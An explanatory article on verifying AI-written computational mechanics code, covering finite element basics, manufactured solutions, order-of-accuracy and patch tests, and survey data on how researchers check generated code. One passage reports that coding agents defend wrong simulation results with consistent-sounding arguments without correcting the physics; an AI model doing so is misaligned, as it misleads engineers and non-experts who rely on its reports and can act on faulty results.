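# Checking AI-written simulation code with the verification benchmarks of computational mechanics

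## What it means to verify a simulation code

Computational mechanics uses mathematical models and numerical methods to predict how physical systems respond to forces, deformation and constraints. Engineers use its programs to design structures and build digital twins of aircraft. Because people act on the results, practitioners have long tested these programs on problems with known answers, a practice called verification. Large language models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, now write simulation programs too, and researchers have begun to test these programs in the same way.

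Most of these programs use the finite element method, which replaces a differential equation with a system of algebraic equations. One small example is enough to show how the method works and where it can go wrong.

### From a loaded bar to a computed displacement

Open Educational Resources' *Finite Element Analysis*, an online course text, works through the full solution for a straight elastic bar of length $L$, fixed to a wall at one end and free at the other. A load pulls the bar lengthwise, away from the wall. Its strength per unit length is $cx$, where $x$ is the distance from the wall and $c$ is a constant. The unknown is $u(x)$, how far the point at $x$ moves.

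Consider a thin slice of the bar. The internal force $N$ on its two faces can differ only by the load on the slice, so $-dN/dx = cx$. Hooke's law makes the force proportional to the local stretch: $N = EA\,du/dx$, where $E$ is the stiffness of the material and $A$ the area of the cross-section. Together these give the differential equation and its boundary conditions:

$$-\frac{d}{dx}\left(EA\,\frac{du}{dx}\right)=cx,\qquad u=0 \text{ at } x=0,\qquad EA\,\frac{du}{dx}=0 \text{ at } x=L.$$

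The bar is simple enough to solve by hand, giving $u = cL^2x/(2EA) - cx^3/(6EA)$. A bracket with holes and a curved edge has no such formula, so engineers need an approximate method.

The method starts by weakening the equation. Regueiro (2024), in *Introduction to Finite Element Analysis*, a set of university course notes, multiplies the equation by an arbitrary weighting function $w(x)$ that vanishes at the wall, integrates along the bar, and integrates by parts. For this bar the result is

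$$\int_0^L \frac{dw}{dx}\,EA\,\frac{du}{dx}\,dx=\int_0^L w\,cx\,dx.$$

This is the weak form. It requires balance in an average sense, for every admissible $w$, whereas the original equation requires balance at each point. The two are equivalent for smooth functions. The weak form has the advantage of containing only first derivatives, so its solution may have kinks.

Next comes the mesh. Divide the bar into four elements of length $h = L/4$ that meet at points called nodes, and assume that the displacement varies linearly within each element. The unknown function has now shrunk to four unknown numbers, the displacements $u_1$ to $u_4$ of the nodes away from the wall. Each element behaves like a spring, and its stiffness matrix relates the displacements of its two ends to the forces there:

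$$\frac{EA}{h}\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Neighbouring elements share a node, so their entries add up at that node. Engineers call this step assembly. With the distributed load converted into forces at the nodes, it produces one global system:

$$\frac{4EA}{L}\begin{pmatrix}2&-1&0&0\\-1&2&-1&0\\0&-1&2&-1\\0&0&-1&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}u_1\\u_2\\u_3\\u_4\end{pmatrix}=cL^2\begin{pmatrix}1/16\\1/8\\3/16\\11/96\end{pmatrix}.$$

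With $L$, $c$, $E$ and $A$ all equal to 1, the computed nodal displacements are 0.122, 0.229, 0.305 and 0.333. Straight lines between these values give the displacement field, and the slope of each line gives the stress in that element. An industrial simulation follows the same sequence in three dimensions, often with nonlinear materials and many time steps, and an error at any stage affects every later stage.

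### Three ways to be wrong

If the program prints the wrong stress, the cause may be in the mesh, the code or the equations.

Discretisation error is the difference between the exact solution of the equations and the solution computed on a finite mesh. In the bar, the nodal displacements happen to be exact, but the computed stress is constant within each element and jumps at every node, while the true stress falls smoothly to zero at the free end. The computed stress in the last element is 0.115 with four elements and 0.060 with eight. This error arises even when nobody has made a mistake, and a finer mesh reduces it further.

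A coding mistake can cause an error that does not shrink as the mesh is refined. Finite element programs usually compute each element's load in a local coordinate that runs from −1 to 1, and the change of coordinate introduces a factor of $h/2$. A programmer who writes $h$ instead doubles every load. The tip of the bar then moves by 0.667 instead of 0.333 on every mesh, however fine. The curve keeps its shape, so plotting it does not reveal the mistake.

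The program may also solve the wrong equations correctly. For example, if the request specifies a load that grows along the bar and the program spreads the same total load evenly, the force at the wall is still 0.5 and the curve still looks sensible, but the tip moves by 0.25 instead of 1/3. The request itself may also misdescribe the bar. The equation above assumes small deformations, which lets Regueiro replace the strain $\ln(1+u/L)$ with $u/L$. With every constant set to 1, however, the bar stretches by a third of its length, where the logarithm is 0.288 and the approximation is 0.333. A real bar stretched that far would not follow the computed solution.

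Each of these errors needs its own kind of check. Code verification checks whether a program solves its stated equations correctly by running it on problems with known answers. The known answer may be a formula like the one for the bar, or a manufactured solution, which is a function chosen in advance, with a problem then built to have it as the answer. Either would expose the doubled load at once. Solution verification estimates the numerical error in one computed result, usually where no exact answer exists. An engineer who had only the two stresses at the free end, 0.115 and 0.060, could use the fact that the mesh size was halved to extrapolate to about 0.005, close to the true value of zero. Roy, in *Review of Code and Solution Verification Procedures for Computational Simulation*, observes that developers generally verify a code once for a given set of coding options, whereas every significantly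 different simulation needs its own solution verification.

Validation compares a simulation with experiment to see whether the equations describe reality well enough. Regueiro asks that the model predict experimental data the modeller has not seen. Adjusting the parameters until the curves agree is only calibration. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) maintains a standard for these terms, *Verification, Validation, and Uncertainty Quantification Terminology in Computational Modeling and Simulation* (2022). Usage still varies a little. SimTK's biomechanics glossary page *Verification* quotes 2006 ASME wording that uses "calculation verification" for what Roy calls "solution verification".

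The evenly spread load could go undetected under both of these definitions. The program would pass code verification, because it does solve the equations written into it. An experiment might reveal the error, but only if somebody runs one, and the engineer would probably suspect the material data first. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics*, point out that verification and validation both assume the input contains the equations its author intended. That assumption is reasonable when the engineer who chose the equations also writes the input, but much less safe when a language model writes it.

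### How a language model writes the code

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary and draws one, which is called sampling. A setting called temperature controls how often it draws less likely tokens. The same request can therefore produce two programs that differ in a variable name or in the whole algorithm, as Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond Pass@k*.

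A model can return different code for the same prompt even at temperature zero, where it always takes the most probable token. Jiang and colleagues describe the output at this setting as deterministic, but Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that commercial interfaces still return different answers to the same prompt. *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026) found 6 to 11 distinct versions of the code per experiment from Anthropic's model Opus 4.6 at temperature zero. Every version was correct and the differences were cosmetic, but in other cases they could change the program's behaviour. This matters for Roy's point that developers verify a code once, because verifying once is enough only if the code stays the same. If an engineer repeats the request next week and gets a new program, the old test results do not verify it.

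In single-pass generation, a model writes the program in one response and never runs it. A coding agent can run its code, read the results and revise before submitting. Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, built a minimal agent that can only run Python and submit. They prompt the model to write tests and fix what fails. The software around the model accepts a submission only if the model has run some code and the latest run ended without an error, but it leaves the quality of the tests up to the model.

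Because a model's output is sampled, it may succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next. Hamdi and colleagues therefore give each model five trials per task and use them to estimate Pass@3, the probability that at least one of three attempts is correct, and Pass^3, the probability that all three are. If a model succeeds in three of the five trials, its estimated Pass@3 is 100%, because only two trials failed and any group of three must include a success. Its estimated Pass^3 is 10%, because only one of the ten possible groups of three consists entirely of successes. A high Pass@3 may be enough for an engineer who can recognise the correct program, but an engineer who cannot needs a high Pass^3.

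### A new solver, or an input for an old one

The model may write a solver from scratch. In *FEM-Bench* (Mohammadzadeh, Shor and colleagues, 2026), a set of test tasks for language models, the models write Python functions that compute an element stiffness matrix, assemble a global one or carry out a complete analysis. If a model wrote the bar example this way, all of the code would be its own work, and any line could contain a mistake. Code verification applies to such a program just as it does to one written by a person.

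The model may instead write an input file or script for an existing solver, such as the open-source MOOSE and FEniCS or the commercial COMSOL. A MOOSE input file lists the mesh, variables, terms of the equations, boundary conditions and materials. For the bar, it would contain entries for the stiffness term, the load and the wall. The factor of $h/2$ is in code that MOOSE's developers wrote, so it doesn't appear in the file. But the model can make the mistake of specifying an evenly spread load just as easily as before. The developers' verification tests can't catch this mistake because they test the solver and don't run the new file.

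To check a generated input, someone has to run it and compare the result with a target, or examine the input itself. *MOOSEnger* (2026) did both for ten MOOSE problems. All ten inputs matched the requested formulation, and eight also ran and kept the error below a set threshold. One of the two failed inputs gave function names where the solver required numbers. Each problem had only one mesh, so the results don't show whether the error shrinks as the mesh is refined. *What Do CAE Simulation Agents Really Need Beyond a Generic Harness?* (2026) covers other benchmarks that accept looser evidence. One for COMSOL accepts a relative error of up to 10%, and one for the simulator Project Chrono has a second language model grade the script on a 100-point rubric.

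The model can write even less of the program. In *PDE-Agents* (2026), the models only fill in parameters for a fixed solver that people had already verified. The paper reports success at the first try in 85.4% of cases, against about 60% in earlier work where GPT-4 wrote complete FEniCS scripts, but it warns against comparing the two figures. A success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how much of the program the model wrote.

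Either product can fail silently, meaning that the simulation runs, converges and looks plausible but is wrong. The doubled load is a silent failure in a solver, and the evenly spread load is one in an input. *False Summit and Silent Drift* (2026) describes simulations that look right to anyone below a certain level of expertise and wrong to anyone above it. People without that expertise have the most reason to ask a model for help. The paper also describes agents that defend a wrong result with sophisticated, internally consistent arguments, so further questions produce more justification without correcting the physics.

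### How researchers say they check

The best evidence on everyday practice is a survey of researchers who program, *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026). They analysed 527 written accounts, each describing one recent task and how the respondent judged the AI's output, and could categorise 506 of them. Nearly all the respondents worked in the United States, mostly at universities, and student research assistants were the largest group.

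Running the code was the most common check, reported in 52.8% of the accounts. Respondents inspected the output in 22.5% and read the code in 19.4%. They compared the output with a known result, the listed check closest to a verification benchmark, in 7.5%. Automated tests appear in 2.8% and review by a colleague in 2.0%. Roy's review ranks an expert's opinion that the output looks correct as the least rigorous criterion for code verification, and a run without error messages does not meet even that criterion.

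The 59 accounts of mathematical and scientific computing, the category that includes simulation, describe somewhat better checking. More than half mention several checks, and only seven respondents did nothing beyond running the code. Some compared their output with published results or textbook examples. Another, who wrote of "heavy math that I didn't fully understand", judged the function only by whether it returned the expected results.

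Respondents' confidence in their own evaluation was not reliably related to which checks they reported, or to how many. Those who were more confident in their evaluation did tend to be more confident in the tool and in their ability to do the task unaided. *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists* (O'Brien, Parker and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper on the same survey, reported a similar pattern for productivity. Across 868 respondents, the strongest predictor of feeling productive was the number of lines of generated code that a person typically accepted at once.

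The respondents were recalling single episodes, and they may check more than they thought worth writing down. They answered in July and August 2025, when 61.7% of them named ChatGPT as their main tool and only 1.4% named Claude Code, an agent that can run the code it writes. Habits may have changed since. Still, a problem with a known answer is a far stricter test than most of these researchers described, and computational mechanics has many such problems. Engineers devised them for programs that people write, maintain and can explain. Is passing them a good reason to trust a program written by a language model?

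## Exact and manufactured solutions and the order-of-accuracy test

The traditional way to verify a code is to compare its output with a formula like the one for the loaded bar and look for differences that discretisation error cannot explain. Roy calls this the method of exact solutions.

However, few exact solutions exist for problems with complicated shapes, nonlinear behaviour or several interacting physical effects, and those that do exist often rely on simplifications that remove the hardest part of the equations.

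Roy's example is Couette flow. A fluid fills the gap between two parallel plates, one plate slides, and the fluid's speed rises linearly from zero at the fixed plate to full speed at the moving one. The Navier–Stokes equations, which govern the flow, contain a diffusion term for the friction between neighbouring layers of fluid. This term depends on the second derivative of the velocity, which is zero for a linear profile. A program with a viscosity ten times too large would therefore still produce the correct profile. Roache (2019) points out in *The Method of Manufactured Solutions for Code Verification* that the advection terms, which describe how moving fluid carries momentum, also vanish. Roache adds that some early accuracy claims for commercial fluid codes were misleading because they rested on Couette flow and similar problems.

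The bar has the same defect. If its stiffness $EA$ varied along its length, the left side of its equation would expand to $-EA\,u'' - (EA)'u'$, where a prime means a derivative with respect to $x$. The second term is zero on a uniform bar, so a program that gave it the wrong sign would still agree with the formula.

### Starting from the answer

The method of manufactured solutions reverses the procedure and builds the problem to fit a chosen answer. This is much easier, because differentiating a function is routine and solving a differential equation often isn't. Roy sets out six steps, which a small example can illustrate:

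1. Choose the governing equations. Take $-u''=f$ on the interval from 0 to 1, the equation of a bar with $EA=1$ under a load $f$.
2. Choose the solution. Take $u=\sin(\pi x)$.
3. Derive the modified equations. Substituting the sine into the left side gives $f=\pi^2\sin(\pi x)$, and evaluating it at the ends gives the boundary conditions $u(0)=u(1)=0$.
4. Solve the resulting problem on several meshes.
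5. Compute the discretisation error on each mesh by comparing the output with $\sin(\pi x)$.
6. Check whether the error shrinks at the rate that theory predicts for the numerical method.

The bar equation already has a place for a load. Where an equation has none, the tester adds one. Roache demonstrates this on the Burgers equation, a simple stand-in for the equations of fluid flow:

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t}+u\frac{\partial u}{\partial x}-\alpha\frac{\partial^2 u}{\partial x^2}=0.$$

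The chosen solution is $U=A+\sin(x-Ct)$, a sine wave travelling at speed $C$. It does not satisfy the equation. Substituting it into the left side gives, instead of zero,

$$Q=-C\cos(x-Ct)+\left[A+\sin(x-Ct)\right]\cos(x-Ct)+\alpha\sin(x-Ct).$$

If the tester replaces the zero on the right side with $Q$, then $U$ becomes an exact solution of the new equation. Each of the three terms on the left contributes to $Q$, so a mistake in any of them changes the computed answer. Nonlinearity makes exact solutions hard to find, but here it only makes the formula for $Q$ longer, and algebra software can derive that formula and convert it to code.

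Roache reuses the same $U$ for a turbulence-like model with two extra terms, and only $Q$ changes. The same $U$ can also test the code with three types of boundary condition, because the solution stays the same whether the tester prescribes its value at an end, its slope, or a combination of the two.

A manufactured solution doesn't have to be physically realistic, because code verification is about mathematics. Roache calls such realism "mere window dressing". Realistic solutions can even be worse, because they often make some terms in the equations tiny. Roy advises smooth functions such as sines and exponentials, with no vanishing derivatives and with terms of comparable size. NETL's *MMS Procedure Overview*, part of a US energy laboratory's software documentation, also warns against solutions that trigger physical limits built into the code. For instance, a code that takes the square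 root of a temperature needs a manufactured temperature that stays positive.

Roache and Steinberg first applied the method in the 1980s, to Fortran code that algebra software had generated. The original three-dimensional program had about 1,800 dense lines, which Roache considers impossible to check by reading, yet the test verified it convincingly. The procedure uses only the program's output, so it is the same for code written by a language model, which does not follow fixed rules as algebra software does.

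The method of manufactured solutions requires a program that accepts an arbitrary source term and arbitrary boundary data. Roy calls the method "code-intrusive" because a tester may have to modify the code first. This can be an obstacle with a closed commercial solver, although Roache notes that the most popular ones already accept source terms. NAFEMS, an association for engineering simulation, commissioned a book on measuring a program's order of accuracy without access to its source code. The user then needs a problem with an exact solution. An engineer who asks a language model for a new solver can request a source-term argument from the start.

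### Measuring the order

Step 6 needs a prediction. In the example, the program divides the interval into equal steps of length $h$ and approximates the second derivative at each node from the values at that node and its two neighbours. These are called central differences. A Taylor expansion shows the error of the approximation:

$$\frac{u(x+h)-2u(x)+u(x-h)}{h^2}=u''(x)+\frac{h^2}{12}\,u''''(x)+\cdots$$

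The terms in $u$, $u'$ and $u'''$ cancel, and the leading error is proportional to $h^2$, so the method has a formal order of accuracy of 2. For finite elements, the formal order comes from interpolation theory.

The observed order comes from the program's output. Suppose that $h$ is small enough for the leading error term to dominate, so that the error is $E=Ch^p$ with some unknown constant $C$. Then a fine mesh gives $E_1=Ch_1^p$ and a coarse mesh gives $E_2=Ch_2^p$. Dividing one by the other removes $C$, and taking logarithms isolates $p$:

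$$\frac{E_2}{E_1}=\left(\frac{h_2}{h_1}\right)^p\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=\frac{\ln(E_2/E_1)}{\ln(h_2/h_1)}.$$

If each mesh halves the previous spacing, a second-order method should cut the error by a factor of about four each time.

In the sine example, the computed solution is the exact one multiplied by a constant slightly above 1, so the relative error is the same at every interior node. The table gives this error for a correct program and for one that mistakenly multiplies the load by 1.01. Each order of accuracy comes from the unrounded errors on a mesh and the next coarser one.

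| Mesh size $h$ | Error, correct program | Observed order | Error, load × 1.01 | Observed order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 0.0530 | | 0.0636 | |
| 1/8 | 0.0130 | 2.03 | 0.0231 | 1.46 |
| 1/16 | 0.0032 | 2.01 | 0.0133 | 0.80 |
| 1/32 | 0.0008 | 2.00 | 0.0108 | 0.29 |

The mistake adds an error of about 1% that does not depend on the mesh. At $h=1/4$ the discretisation error is five times as large and mostly hides it. As the mesh gets finer, the discretisation error shrinks but the 1% remains, so the total errors on successive meshes become nearly equal and the observed order falls towards zero.

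The procedure is the same for a full-sized code. Roy describes a test of two aerodynamics codes, Premo and Wind, on the equations for a frictionless gas. The manufactured density, pressure and velocity were built from sines and cosines. In both codes, the density error fell at close to second order over five meshes, from 9 × 9 to 129 × 129 nodes. The order of accuracy clearly settled at 2 for Premo but seemed to level off slightly above 2 for Wind, and Roy suggests using a finer mesh to resolve the question. Roy counts both codes as verified, but only "for the options examined".

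### Why the order is the hardest criterion to meet

Roy ranks four criteria for accepting a code. From least to most rigorous, they are expert judgment, measuring the error and deciding that it is small enough, checking that the error shrinks as the mesh gets finer, and checking that it shrinks at the predicted rate.

The program with the faulty load passes all but the last. Its output is a clean sine curve that is one or two per cent too tall on all but the coarsest mesh, an error no expert would notice in a plot. A tester who allowed a 5% error on the mesh with $h=1/8$ would have accepted the program, since its error there is 2.3%. Checking for convergence does not help much either, because the error falls with every refinement in the table. However, the observed order is already wrong on the first pair of meshes, at 1.46 instead of 2.

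One reason for the difference is that "small enough" has no natural definition. The tester has to pick a tolerance, and a loose one lets real mistakes through. The order of accuracy has a definite target, which comes from analysis of the method.

The order-of-accuracy test is also sensitive because accurate methods depend on exact cancellation. The central difference is second-order only because its weights of 1, −2 and 1 make the lower-order terms cancel, and a wrong weight brings them back. Wu and Mitchell's *Mutant Accuracy Testing for Assessing the Implementation of Numerical Algorithms* describes high-accuracy algorithms as apparently "fragile by design" to errors in their parameters. In Roache's experience, analysts new to the test doubt that it can detect subtle mistakes, and those who still dislike it after seeing examples usually find it too sensitive. A less accurate formula at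 a single boundary point may reduce the whole solution from second order to first while barely changing the size of the error.

The test still requires judgment, because the observed order never matches the formal one exactly. Wu and Mitchell ask whether a fourth-order method is correct if its measured order is 3.95, or 3.89. The textbooks they quote expect agreement to about two significant figures, or three at most. That may be too loose on coarse meshes. If the faulty program in the example multiplied the load by 1.001 instead of 1.01, its observed orders would be 1.95, 1.73 and 1.23. Someone who stopped after two meshes would probably accept the 1.95. Detecting smaller mistakes requires finer meshes, and in three dimensions each halving of the mesh size multiplies the number of elements by eight.

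Correct code can also fail the order-of-accuracy test. Many programs solve their equations by repeated approximation and stop when the answer has almost stopped changing. If they stop too early, the remaining error distorts the measured order of accuracy. Roy recommends keeping this error and the rounding error at least 100 times smaller than the discretisation error. Roache warns that the default stopping rules in commercial fluid codes are often far too lax for this.

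The test problem may contain a mistake. Rider, a reviewer whom Roache quotes, objects that source terms are hard to derive, prone to error and a heavy burden on development teams. Roache accepts the burden but thinks that traditional tests are more error-prone, and that one thorough manufactured solution can replace about ten simplified classical ones. For a code with 100 combinations of options, that would cut the number of mesh-refinement studies from 1,000 to 100. If a mistake in the source term makes the test fail, somebody will look for the cause. A mistake that happened to match one in the program would be worse, because the test would pass.

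### Planted mistakes and real ones

Salari and Knupp (2000), in *Code Verification by the Method of Manufactured Solutions*, ran a blind test of how many mistakes the method catches in practice. Salari had written and verified a fluid dynamics code with many options that solved the full time-dependent Navier–Stokes equations for both compressible and incompressible flow. Knupp then deliberately put mistakes into the code, and Salari tested the altered versions without knowing what Knupp had changed. Roache gives the figures from this test.

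The study covered 21 cases. One was a placebo with no mistake, and several concerned something other than the solution, such as a wrong time step or an error in processing the output. Ten cases contained a coding mistake that would affect accuracy, and the method caught all ten, along with several less serious ones. It missed several of what Roache calls formal mistakes, which did not change the rate of convergence and which nobody had expected the test to find.

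This is good evidence, but it comes from only ten mistakes. Even if those ten were a random sample of accuracy-affecting mistakes, a method that missed 26% of such mistakes would catch all ten about one time in twenty. But an expert in the method chose them rather than sampling at random, and the person running the tests had written the code. A language model may make other kinds of mistakes, such as correctly implementing the wrong boundary condition.

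In *Verification of Transport Codes by the Method of Manufactured Solutions*, Shawn Pautz of Los Alamos National Laboratory applied the method to Attila, a finite element code that calculates how radiation moves through materials, and found mistakes that nobody had planted. The first tests used solutions so simple that Attila should have reproduced them exactly, but it did not. Pautz traced the errors to the routines that read the input, and also found a division by zero that occurred when two scattering coefficients were equal. A later test on infrared radiation exposed a mistake in how Attila handled boundary data.

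Two further discrepancies in Attila had other causes. The first came from how Pautz supplied the source term. Pautz initially evaluated the formula at points in the mesh, which was too crude, and the correct order appeared only after Pautz applied the same weighting that the finite element method uses. The second came from an error in the theory. Pautz and colleagues had believed that every quantity in Attila converged at third order, but the tests showed third order only for averages over the whole problem and second order for the detailed solution. Their earlier analysis had covered only one spatial dimension.

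So a wrong order may come from a fault in the program, the test problem or the prediction, and Pautz concludes that, strictly, telling these apart requires mathematical analysis as well as the test. Roache would call such a code verified at whatever order it shows, with less confidence if that order differs from theory. Pautz's stricter position seems safer for generated code. If an engineer asks for a second-order method and the language model writes a first-order one, the program will converge steadily to the right answer at the wrong rate. Only someone with an independent prediction of the order will know that the program isn't the one requested.

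Knupp, Ober and Bond later planted typing errors in a simpler program, which solved a one-dimensional equation, according to a seminar abstract from Sandia, a US national laboratory. The effects ranged from solutions that blew up, which any user would notice, to solutions that converged to a wrong answer. A test that checked only for convergence, without comparing the result with an exact solution, would miss the wrong answers.

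Wu and Mitchell planted mistakes systematically. They used a tool that makes one small change at a time to a program by deleting a statement, reversing a condition, replacing a constant or an arithmetic operator, or multiplying an assigned value by a constant. From short programs for three standard tasks (numerical integration, curve fitting with cubic splines and solving ordinary differential equations), it generated 184, 677 and 531 altered versions, respectively. Software engineers normally use such versions to measure how good a set of tests is, but Wu and Mitchell wanted to use them to judge the program itself. They reasoned that almost any change to a correct fourth-order program should make it less accurate, whereas a program that already contains a mistake has less accuracy to lose.

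To check this, they wrote 40 faulty programs by hand and altered those in the same way. Most alterations reduced accuracy, but the comparison could not reliably separate correct programs from faulty ones. Of the nine faulty integration programs, three were about as fragile as the correct one and two were more fragile. The share of altered versions that kept their accuracy was 5–9% for the correct integration program and well under 1% for the correct spline program, so no single threshold would work for both. Wu and Mitchell concluded that small programs with artificial mistakes were not enough, and began collecting real ones from open-source projects. They did not measure how many of the altered versions an order-of-accuracy test would catch, so their study does not extend Salari and Knupp's result.

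It does identify a kind of mistake the order test misses. One of the two especially fragile programs had an added error proportional to $h^4$, the same power of $h$ as the method's own discretisation error. Something similar can happen in the sine example if the program replaces the load at each node with the average of the loads at the two neighbouring nodes. The errors on the first three meshes become 0.255, 0.064 and 0.016, almost five times those of the correct program, but the observed orders are 1.99 and 2.00. Wu and Mitchell think it debatable whether such a program is faulty, since it still converges to the right answer at the right rate. An engineer who can run only one coarse mesh might consider it faulty. Predicting the size of the correct program's error, here about $\pi^2h^2/12$, as well as its rate would expose the problem.

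### What the test leaves out

A manufactured solution tests only the terms that it makes nonzero, so a careless choice can leave terms untested, as Couette flow does. Roache gives the example of a sum of three functions, one of time, one of $x$ and one of $y$. However complicated these functions are, the mixed derivative $\partial^2u/\partial x\,\partial y$ of their sum is zero. In two-dimensional elasticity, mixed derivatives link the displacements in the two directions, so a program could get this link completely wrong and still pass.

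The sine example can also miss two mistakes. The solution is zero at both ends, so a program that set the end displacements to zero regardless of the input would still show second-order convergence. The load is symmetric about the middle, so a program that applied it back to front would also pass. Choosing $u=e^x$ instead would expose both mistakes. Neither gap shows up in the results, so a tester can find them only by considering which mistakes the chosen function could hide.

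The test also checks only the code that it runs. A large program may offer dozens of element types, material models and solvers, and Roy notes that each option that changes the equations needs its own source terms. Pautz tested a large part of Attila but left out some options and problem types, such as electron transport.

Knupp and Ober (2008), in *A Code Verification Checklist*, propose that developers make a table for each intended application, listing the features it needs and the tests each feature has passed. The developers grade every feature from 0 to 3. A feature that has passed no test gets 0, while a grade of 3 requires tests that cover all aspects of the feature and compare the output with an exact solution on successively finer meshes. Knupp and Ober rate judgment by eye as a weak criterion and comparison with another numerical solution as a medium one. The whole code gets the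 lowest grade of any feature, so one untested feature brings it to 0. A program that a language model writes for a single problem may have few features, so its table would be short.

Roache argues that verifying a code, like proving a theorem, can be finished. Once a code has passed a test that exercises every term for a given combination of options, he considers further tests on simpler problems "nearly pointless", except for training. This holds only until someone changes the code, so large computing centres sometimes rerun verification tests daily. PyLith's *Method of Manufactured Solutions* describes tests of this kind for one finite element code. A newly generated program needs the whole test again, but the manufactured solution and its source term can be reused, so most of the extra effort is computing time.

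Solutions with jumps or kinks are another difficulty, because the predicted order usually assumes a smooth solution. In 2005, Roy called shock waves and material interfaces an open research issue. Roache lists several later methods for them, but the difficulty remains. Freno, Matula and colleagues (2025), in *Code-Verification Techniques for an Arbitrary-Depth Electromagnetic Slot Model*, test a code that simulates electromagnetic fields leaking through narrow gaps in shielding. The code should converge at second order, but the model places a wire on a surface, which creates a discontinuity and lowers the rate on that surface to first order. A coding mistake that also lowered the rate to first order could therefore go unnoticed. Freno and colleagues can remove the discontinuity from the equations for the test, which restores a clean prediction, but for a slightly different problem from the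 one the code will eventually solve.

Developers sometimes test a difficult part of the code separately, such as the algorithm that handles shock waves, and assume it will behave the same way in the complete program. Roache says that this can save an enormous amount of work but requires some knowledge of how the code is built, which makes it harder to convince reviewers and regulators. Convincing them is even harder if the engineer has not read the generated code.

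The order-of-accuracy test does not detect mistakes that affect only speed or robustness. A solver that needs a thousand iterations where ten would do still gives the same answer, and Roache does not regard this as a matter for code verification. A smooth problem on a regular mesh also does not show whether the program will crash on a badly shaped mesh. Roy recommends stretched and skewed meshes for a more general test.

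For generated code, the most important omission is that the test does not check the load and boundary data of the engineer's problem, because a manufactured solution replaces them with its own. In the example of the evenly spread load, the test would overwrite the mistaken line and never run it. The test also assumes that the program solves the equations, since a program that just returned $\sin(\pi x)$ would have no error on any mesh.

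## Patch tests, benchmark suites and what passing them is taken to show

The order-of-accuracy test needs several meshes and usually a program that accepts a source term. Structural engineers also use two kinds of test that take less work. A patch test needs one mesh of a few elements, and a benchmark suite is a published set of problems, usually with a single target number for each.

### The patch test

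As a mesh becomes finer, the stress within each element becomes closer to uniform. An element that cannot reproduce a uniform stress may therefore give a wrong answer even on the finest mesh. The patch test imposes a uniform strain on a small group of elements and checks that every element shows the right stress.

MacNeal and Harder (1985), in *A Proposed Standard Set of Problems to Test Finite Element Accuracy*, give the data for such a test on a flat plate. Both worked for the company behind MSC/NASTRAN, a commercial finite element program. The test has four steps:

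1. Draw a rectangle 0.24 wide and 0.12 high. Place four nodes inside it at irregular positions, such as (0.04, 0.02) and (0.18, 0.03), and join them to each other and to the corners. This gives five quadrilaterals, none of them a rectangle.
2. Choose displacements that vary linearly with position: $u=10^{-3}(x+y/2)$ horizontally and $v=10^{-3}(y+x/2)$ vertically. Strains are derivatives of displacements, so the two stretches and the shear are all 0.001 everywhere.
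3. Impose these displacements at the four corners only.
4. Let the program compute the rest. The node at (0.04, 0.02) should move 0.00005 to the right and 0.00004 upwards. If the material has a stiffness of $10^6$ and a Poisson's ratio (its sideways contraction when stretched) of 0.25, every element should show a direct stress of 1,333 in both directions and a shear stress of 400.

A uniform stress is in balance without any load, so the patch test uses a manufactured solution that needs no source term. Ordinary elements can also represent linear displacements exactly, which leaves no discretisation error. Any difference from the exact solution larger than rounding error therefore points to a fault in the element or its code, and the tester doesn't have to refine the mesh or argue about a tolerance.

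The irregular shapes are essential because some errors don't show up when the elements are all the same size. For example, suppose a bar of length 1 is fixed at one end, pulled out by 0.001 at the other, and divided into two elements by a single node. In a uniform stretch, a node at distance $x$ from the fixed end moves by $0.001x$. If the program mistakenly gives both elements the same stiffness, based on their average length, it moves the node by 0.0005 wherever the node is placed. That is correct for a node in the middle, but a node at 0.3 should move by 0.0003, and the strain in the shorter element is 0.00167 instead of 0.001.

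Similar mistakes can go unnoticed in two-dimensional programs. These programs usually compute an element's stiffness on a standard square, then map the square onto the element's real shape. The mapping scales area by the same factor everywhere if the element is a rectangle or a parallelogram, but by a varying factor if it is irregular. A program that calculates the factor only at the centre will pass tests on square elements and fail on irregular ones. A language model that checked its own three-dimensional element only on a cube could miss the same mistake. MacNeal and Harder warn that the standard shape may be the only one a developer has tried, and ask for tests on elements that are elongated, skewed, tapered and warped.

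*The patch test* (1986) treats passing the test as a necessary condition for convergence, equivalent to consistency, which means that the discrete equations approach the differential equation as the mesh is refined. This is a more careful position than the view that an element that passes will converge to the correct solution of any problem. Convergence also requires stability, which an extended form of the test can check. An unstable element may have a spurious mechanism, a pattern of deformation that it does not resist. Such an element can reproduce a uniform strain and still give useless results under other loads.

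MacNeal and Harder acknowledge that even guaranteed convergence may be too slow to be useful. MacNeal later proved, as Pfefferkorn and Betsch (2021) explain, that no element of arbitrary shape with a symmetric stiffness matrix can both pass the patch test and be exact for more complicated deformations, such as bending. Some error is therefore unavoidable in an element that passes, and other tests are needed to measure it.

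### A set of problems that elements had failed

MacNeal and Harder add seven such problems to the patch tests, including beams, a curved roof, a spherical shell and a thick cylinder. One is a straight cantilever, a beam fixed at one end. The tester divides it into six elements of equal volume, first rectangles, then trapezoids, then parallelograms, so any difference in the results comes from their shape alone. The cylinder's material is almost incompressible, which makes some elements "lock", or behave far too stiffly. Each type of element gets a letter grade for each problem, from A for an error within 2% to F for an error above 50%.

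The set grew out of dissatisfaction with developers' own tests, which MacNeal and Harder complain cover too few conditions and rarely include a bad result, since developers fix the bugs they find before publishing. The developers of their own product, for example, had tested two early plate-bending elements on a single problem, a rectangular plate under a sideways load. Later verification problems revealed no weakness either, because people had chosen them to agree well with theory. The new tests exposed many weaknesses. MacNeal had designed both QUAD2, which uses one of those early elements and which many NASTRAN users still relied on, and the newer QUAD8, and both failed the patch test for bending.

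Every element in MSC/NASTRAN had needed revision after users ran into trouble, and much of the problem set came from those failures, so the set is a good record of how elements designed by people fail. A language model may make some of the same mistakes, but nobody chose these problems to catch the mistakes a model makes.

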